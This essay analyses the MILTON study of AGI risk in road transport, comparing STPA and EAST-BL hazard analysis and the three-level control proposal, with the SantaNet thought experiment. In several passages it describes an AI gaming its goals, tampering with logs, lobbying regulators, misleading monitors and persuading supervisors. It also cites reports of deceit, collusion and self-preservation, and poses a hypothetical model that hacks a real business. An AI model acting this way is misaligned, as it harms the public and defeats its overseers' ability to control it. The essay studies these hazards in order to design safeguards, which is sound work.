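They judged that existing defence design processes could handle most of the performance risks, but that two categories of risk, goal alignment and super-intelligence, were new to conventional safety management.

When a radar fails or a pilot misreads an instrument, a safety manager can compare what happened with what should have happened and correct the difference. An aircraft with badly chosen goals, like the hypothetical AGI told to prevent HIV, may have no such fault to correct. Safety managers also rely on a supervisor who understands the system well enough to overrule it, which a super-intelligent system would not have.

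The claim of novelty is stronger for super-intelligence than for misaligned goals. Safety researchers have long studied organisations that pursue one goal at the expense of another, as in Rasmussen's account of companies drifting towards cheaper and riskier work. AGI is new in that the machine itself would make the trade-off, perhaps faster than anyone could notice. Regulators may still have more relevant experience with misaligned goals than the study suggests, although they gained it with companies, which respond to fines and prosecutions.

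### Comparison with hazard analysis of present-day AI

Other safety researchers have recently applied a related method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to existing kinds of AI. STPA comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, whose theory of accidents also underlies the road transport model that the MILTON team used. An analyst using STPA draws a hierarchy of controllers, showing the commands that each can give and the feedback it receives. The analyst then asks when a command would be unsafe and what could lead to it.

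Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to build a set of prompts for finding ways that people could lose control of an AI system. They tried the prompts on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. They left open whether the prompts would work for AGI, because there can't be any evidence yet. With MILTON, by contrast, Carden and his co-authors chose to start before the system exists, accepting that nobody could test their forecast yet.

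In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents rather than studying a particular one. One danger they identified is that the safety team orders the agent to shut down after it has done the damage. This could happen because the warning sat in a queue, or because the company's procedure for approving a shutdown took too long.

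EAST-BL could easily miss this case, because the information arrives, but too late. STPA analysts routinely look for such problems. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software built on machine learning. Analysts use its checklist to consider what would happen if an action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early, whereas EAST-BL covers only absent actions.

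STPA doesn't solve every problem with the MILTON study, however. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also don't estimate likelihood or severity, explaining that such figures would give a false impression of precision without operating data. A company that runs coding agents has this data and could check each hazard against its own records to decide which to deal with first, but nobody will have such records for MILTON unless someone builds it.

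Even STPA has trouble with an AI that works against its controllers. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, argues that AI differs from other technology because it can act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. For example, it could tamper with the logs a company relies on or lobby the regulator. A safety analyst then has to consider, as a security engineer would, which channels the AI could corrupt, as well as which might fail by accident.

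Asking more questions takes more work, and both STPA studies of software used language models to help with it. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest possible causes of each unsafe command, much as Carden had suggested using AI to handle the volume of analysis. They warn that this can skew which dangers people consider, so they treat the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

EAST-BL's main advantage is its breadth. Carlucci and colleagues limited their system to the company, and their STPA model has three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the AI agent. MILTON's network extends to insurers, police, cyclists and the media, which is how the team noticed public distrust and manipulation through apps. An analyst could use EAST to work out who needs which information, then use the STPA checklist to examine what would happen if the information in each transfer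 were late or wrong.

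## Controls on developers, on the AI and on the society around it

The MILTON study discusses risks much more than remedies, but the group had proposed a general remedy before it had a list of risks. In their January 2019 article for The Conversation, Salmon, Hancock and Carden called for controls on the people who design and develop AGI, controls built into the AGI, and controls on the wider system in which it will operate.

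### What the controls would be

The controls on developers are the vaguest. Salmon, Hancock and Carden gave no examples in 2019, and Thompson, Salmon and colleagues mentioned only "regulations on AGI designers" in *The ghost of Christmas yet to come* (2020). In the road study, McLean and colleagues were more specific, wanting developers to use complete, diverse and high-quality training data. A regulator could apply this by banning anyone from switching MILTON on until an outside inspector has checked its crash records.

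The 2019 article lists "common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules as controls on the AGI itself. Morals are a hoped-for result, and an engineer can't install them. McLean and colleagues came closer to a specification by suggesting minimum and maximum priority levels for MILTON's competing tasks and goals, and enough common-sense knowledge for it to reach reasonable conclusions when data is missing.

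The designers would have to set those levels carefully. The same study predicts that MILTON will probably recommend abolishing the road system as it learns how many people the roads injure and how much they cost and pollute. A minimum priority for safety wouldn't prevent this, because closing the roads would eliminate crashes. The designers would also need to set a minimum priority for getting people to their destinations.

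Controls on the wider system include regulation, codes of practice, standard operating procedures, monitoring and infrastructure. Thompson and colleagues added engineering controls in other technologies. One example would be a switch that lets the police override MILTON and run a junction's traffic lights by hand.

The authors sort controls by what they act on, so regulation appears both among the controls on developers and among those on the wider system. For example, a law that licenses AGI developers belongs to the first group, and a law on when a traffic AGI may close a motorway belongs to the second.

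The 2019 article proposes a cycle of modelling to find the missing controls. Analysts map the existing controls, model how an AGI would probably behave among them, and identify the risks. They then design new controls and run the model again to see whether the risks have gone. *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (2024) provides the map for Australian roads, and the MILTON team used it to identify risks. The team stopped there and called for further research to develop the controls. Only the second run of the model could show that a proposed control works, even in the model.

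Nearly five years after the first article, the group was still naming places for controls more often than specifying the controls. The list does help a government notice that it has, say, plenty of rules for operators and none for developers, but it doesn't specify what the rules should require. The 2019 article also promises too much when it says that HFE's models of thinking and decision-making can "ensure" that AGIs have humanistic values. Those models describe how people make decisions, which isn't enough to make a machine decide the same way.

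### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that an AGI could cause a disaster while doing what its designers asked. Besides the AGI that prevents HIV by killing everyone who carries it, the 2019 article describes a hypothetical military drone that wipes out a community to be sure of destroying one target.

The examples depend on a machine clever enough to carry out such a plan but too literal to see that nobody wanted it. They are less convincing now that chatbots can explain why killing the patients is not a cure. It is much easier to believe that a system may pursue its task in ways its makers would reject, and this weaker claim still means that checking a machine for faults isn't enough.

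The next premise is that harm arises from interactions across the whole system. Salmon states it most plainly in *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, an article he wrote alone in February 2025, during the week of an international AI summit in Paris. Sixty countries at the summit signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The myths are that AGI is only science fiction, that present-day AI is nothing to worry about, that it is too stupid to be hard to control, that regulation is enough, and that the technology alone creates the risk.

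Against the last of these, Salmon argues that people, data, organisations and procedures are parts of the system too, and that because safety depends on how they all interact, controls should target the interactions rather than each part separately. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with the group's own proposal, which sorts controls by whether they apply to developers, the AI or everything else. Some of the most useful controls would govern interactions between these parts. For instance, a developer might have to tell the road authority what an update has changed before MILTON installs it, a control that could easily be missed if the three lists were drawn up separately.

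Another premise, from Salmon's answer to the myth about regulation, is that no single control is reliable. He calls the European Union's AI Act a step in the right direction that still needs a huge amount of work. He would supplement it with codes of practice, standards, training, performance measurement, security and privacy controls, and systems for reporting and learning from incidents.

Several unreliable controls can add up to a reliable system, but only if they tend not to fail together, a condition that the group's public articles don't discuss. Suppose that each of three controls misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. If the same weakness defeats all three, the share is still one in ten, and the second and third controls add no protection. The case for controls at every level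 therefore depends on how independent the controls are, and their number is a poor guide to safety.

Not every hazard needs a control at every level. *Engineering a Safer World* quotes Nancy Leveson as requiring only that responsibility for safety be "distributed in an appropriate way throughout the sociotechnical system", which is a more modest requirement and probably a better one. One very good control may be appropriate for some hazards, while for others, overlapping mechanisms can make the system incoherent, as Carden's study of adventure regulation shows.

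The last premise is that governments must write rules before an AGI exists. In 2019 Salmon, Hancock and Carden argued that an AGI might improve itself exponentially, so rules written after one appeared would come too late. They reported estimates that AGI would arrive between 2029 and the end of the century, and called the next decade or so critical.

The usual objection is that rules change more slowly than AI, which *Engineering a Safer World* discusses as the "regulatory lag dilemma". Starting early is one answer, but early rules may not suit later systems. The 2019 article's examples of existing AI were Tesla's self-driving cars, IBM's Watson and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Detailed rules written for those systems would have been poorly suited to a chatbot that also writes software. Generic rules, which Carden prefers in outdoor safety, make more sense here than detailed ones.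 A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would have applied to all of these systems without amendment.

### SantaNet

Carden and his co-authors have presented the argument to the public several times. Carden gave an interview to the Sydney radio station 2SER. In *Artificial General intelligence*, the station introduces the interview with Amazon's Alexa and self-driving cars, then asks what happens if the next generation goes wrong. It describes AGI as starting to emerge, a stronger claim than Carden's papers make.

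In an article published on 23 December 2020, Thompson and colleagues, including Carden, imagined replacing Santa with an AGI called SantaNet, whose goal is to deliver gifts to all the world's deserving children in one night. The world has about two billion children under 14, and SantaNet could make its task easier by reducing the number who count as deserving. It could raise the standard of good behaviour or give children incentives to misbehave. If only ten million still qualified, SantaNet could meet its goal in full by delivering ten million presents.

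The article ends with the three kinds of control but doesn't match them to the harms. Two of the harms illustrate what matching them would involve.

SantaNet might put children under covert surveillance all year to learn who has been good. Society's obvious control is privacy law, but regulators can act only on surveillance they know about. Phone and toy makers could block outside access to the cameras and microphones in their products, which would work even if nobody discovered the plan. A built-in rule against watching children would stop SantaNet earlier, but it might obey the rule and buy the same information from schools. The best remedy is for the developers to drop the test of good behaviour, so that SantaNet has no reason to watch anyone.

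Dropping the test makes Christmas Eve harder, because SantaNet now has to reach all two billion children. Thompson and colleagues asked how it would respond if its drones were refused airspace and it could no longer finish before sunrise. The control on the wider system has already worked here, since an aviation authority has refused the flights, and the danger is in how SantaNet responds. The most direct remedy is a built-in decision rule that makes SantaNet accept the refusal and report which presents it couldn't deliver. Drone makers could add a safeguard by building hardware that won't fly in closed airspace, and the developers could have allowed a second night for deliveries.

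The two harms therefore need different controls, and the best remedy for the surveillance adds to the pressure on the airspace. This conflict is a better argument for looking at the whole system than the article's general statements. The surveillance is also less far-fetched than the elves. McLean and colleagues expected MILTON to need widespread monitoring and information about people's satisfaction, health and well-being to do its job, and they asked how much of it society would accept.

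The proposal is hard to reconcile with the article's statement, about parents who find a drone in their child's bedroom, that confrontations with a super-intelligent system "will have only one outcome". If that is literally true, an aviation authority will do no better than the parents, and most controls on the wider system are useless once SantaNet is running. Hancock took nearly this view in 2023 when he predicted that an AGI would probably break whatever limits people set. In the arithmetic above, a sufficiently capable AGI is the common weakness that defeats every control at once, because it could persuade its supervisor, mislead the monitoring system and find a gap in the rules.

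The proposal survives this objection only in part. Some controls don't depend on outwitting the AI, and the clearest examples are those on developers, which take effect before there is an AI to resist them. A licensing authority can refuse to let anyone build SantaNet, and a company that never connects it to drones has less to fear from it. The objection is therefore a reason to put most of the effort into controls on developers, which the group has specified least. The other controls are still worth having against systems that are capable but not super-intelligent.

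### Trying the controls on present-day AI

Systems of that kind already exist. In the article that UniSC republished, Salmon wrote that present-day AI was already doing harm, for example in fatal road and aviation crashes, and that AI systems had engaged in deceit, collusion, hacking and self-preservation. He thought it did not matter whether this behaviour counts as intelligence, because it can hurt people either way. People can therefore try out the group's proposal on current systems without waiting for AGI.

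In a hypothetical accident, a company tests how well its model can break into computers and tells the model that every target is simulated. But an engineer has left the test connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a real business, carrying on despite signs that the target is real.

In the group's terms, a control on the developer and a control inside the AI both failed. Either might have been enough, since a properly isolated test would have left the model nothing real to attack, and a more cautious model would have stopped when it detected signs that the target was real. That is a good reason to have both. But the failures are probably not independent, because the test included a false assurance that everything was simulated, which gave the model a reason to dismiss those signs.

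An accident like this would also fit Carden's remark that researchers had neglected the hazards of the early stages of AGI development, because a capable model that was set up carelessly could cause one without being super-intelligent.

The remedies on the developer's side are easy to specify. A second engineer could check that the test machines have no internet connection, and someone with the authority to stop the test could watch it. Making sure that a company keeps such rules is harder. A company that wrote its own rules can drop them when a deadline approaches, so Carden's warning against relying on an industry to regulate itself also applies here.

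Of the controls on the wider system, the incident reporting Salmon asked for would probably help most, because other companies may be running tests with the same weakness. They can learn from the accident only if somebody tells them about it, and the company responsible may prefer not to.

Companies in different countries would need a shared reporting system, and the 2025 Paris summit suggests that governments would find it hard to agree on one. Britain objected that the summit's declaration did too little about global governance and national security, and the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's regulation of AI as excessive.

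For some hazards, no single developer would clearly be responsible. Salmon wrote in 2025 that little work had been done on how different AI systems interact, and that this would matter more as AI agents, which carry out tasks with more autonomy, became common. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues imagined an extreme case in which SantaNet, a hypothetical AGI, might come into conflict with AGIs working on climate change or food security, or they might all conclude that their goals require far fewer people. Each developer could test its own system thoroughly and still miss a danger that appears only when the systems interact. A government could require developers to test their systems together, but it would first have to decide who pays for the test and who has to change their system if it goes badly.
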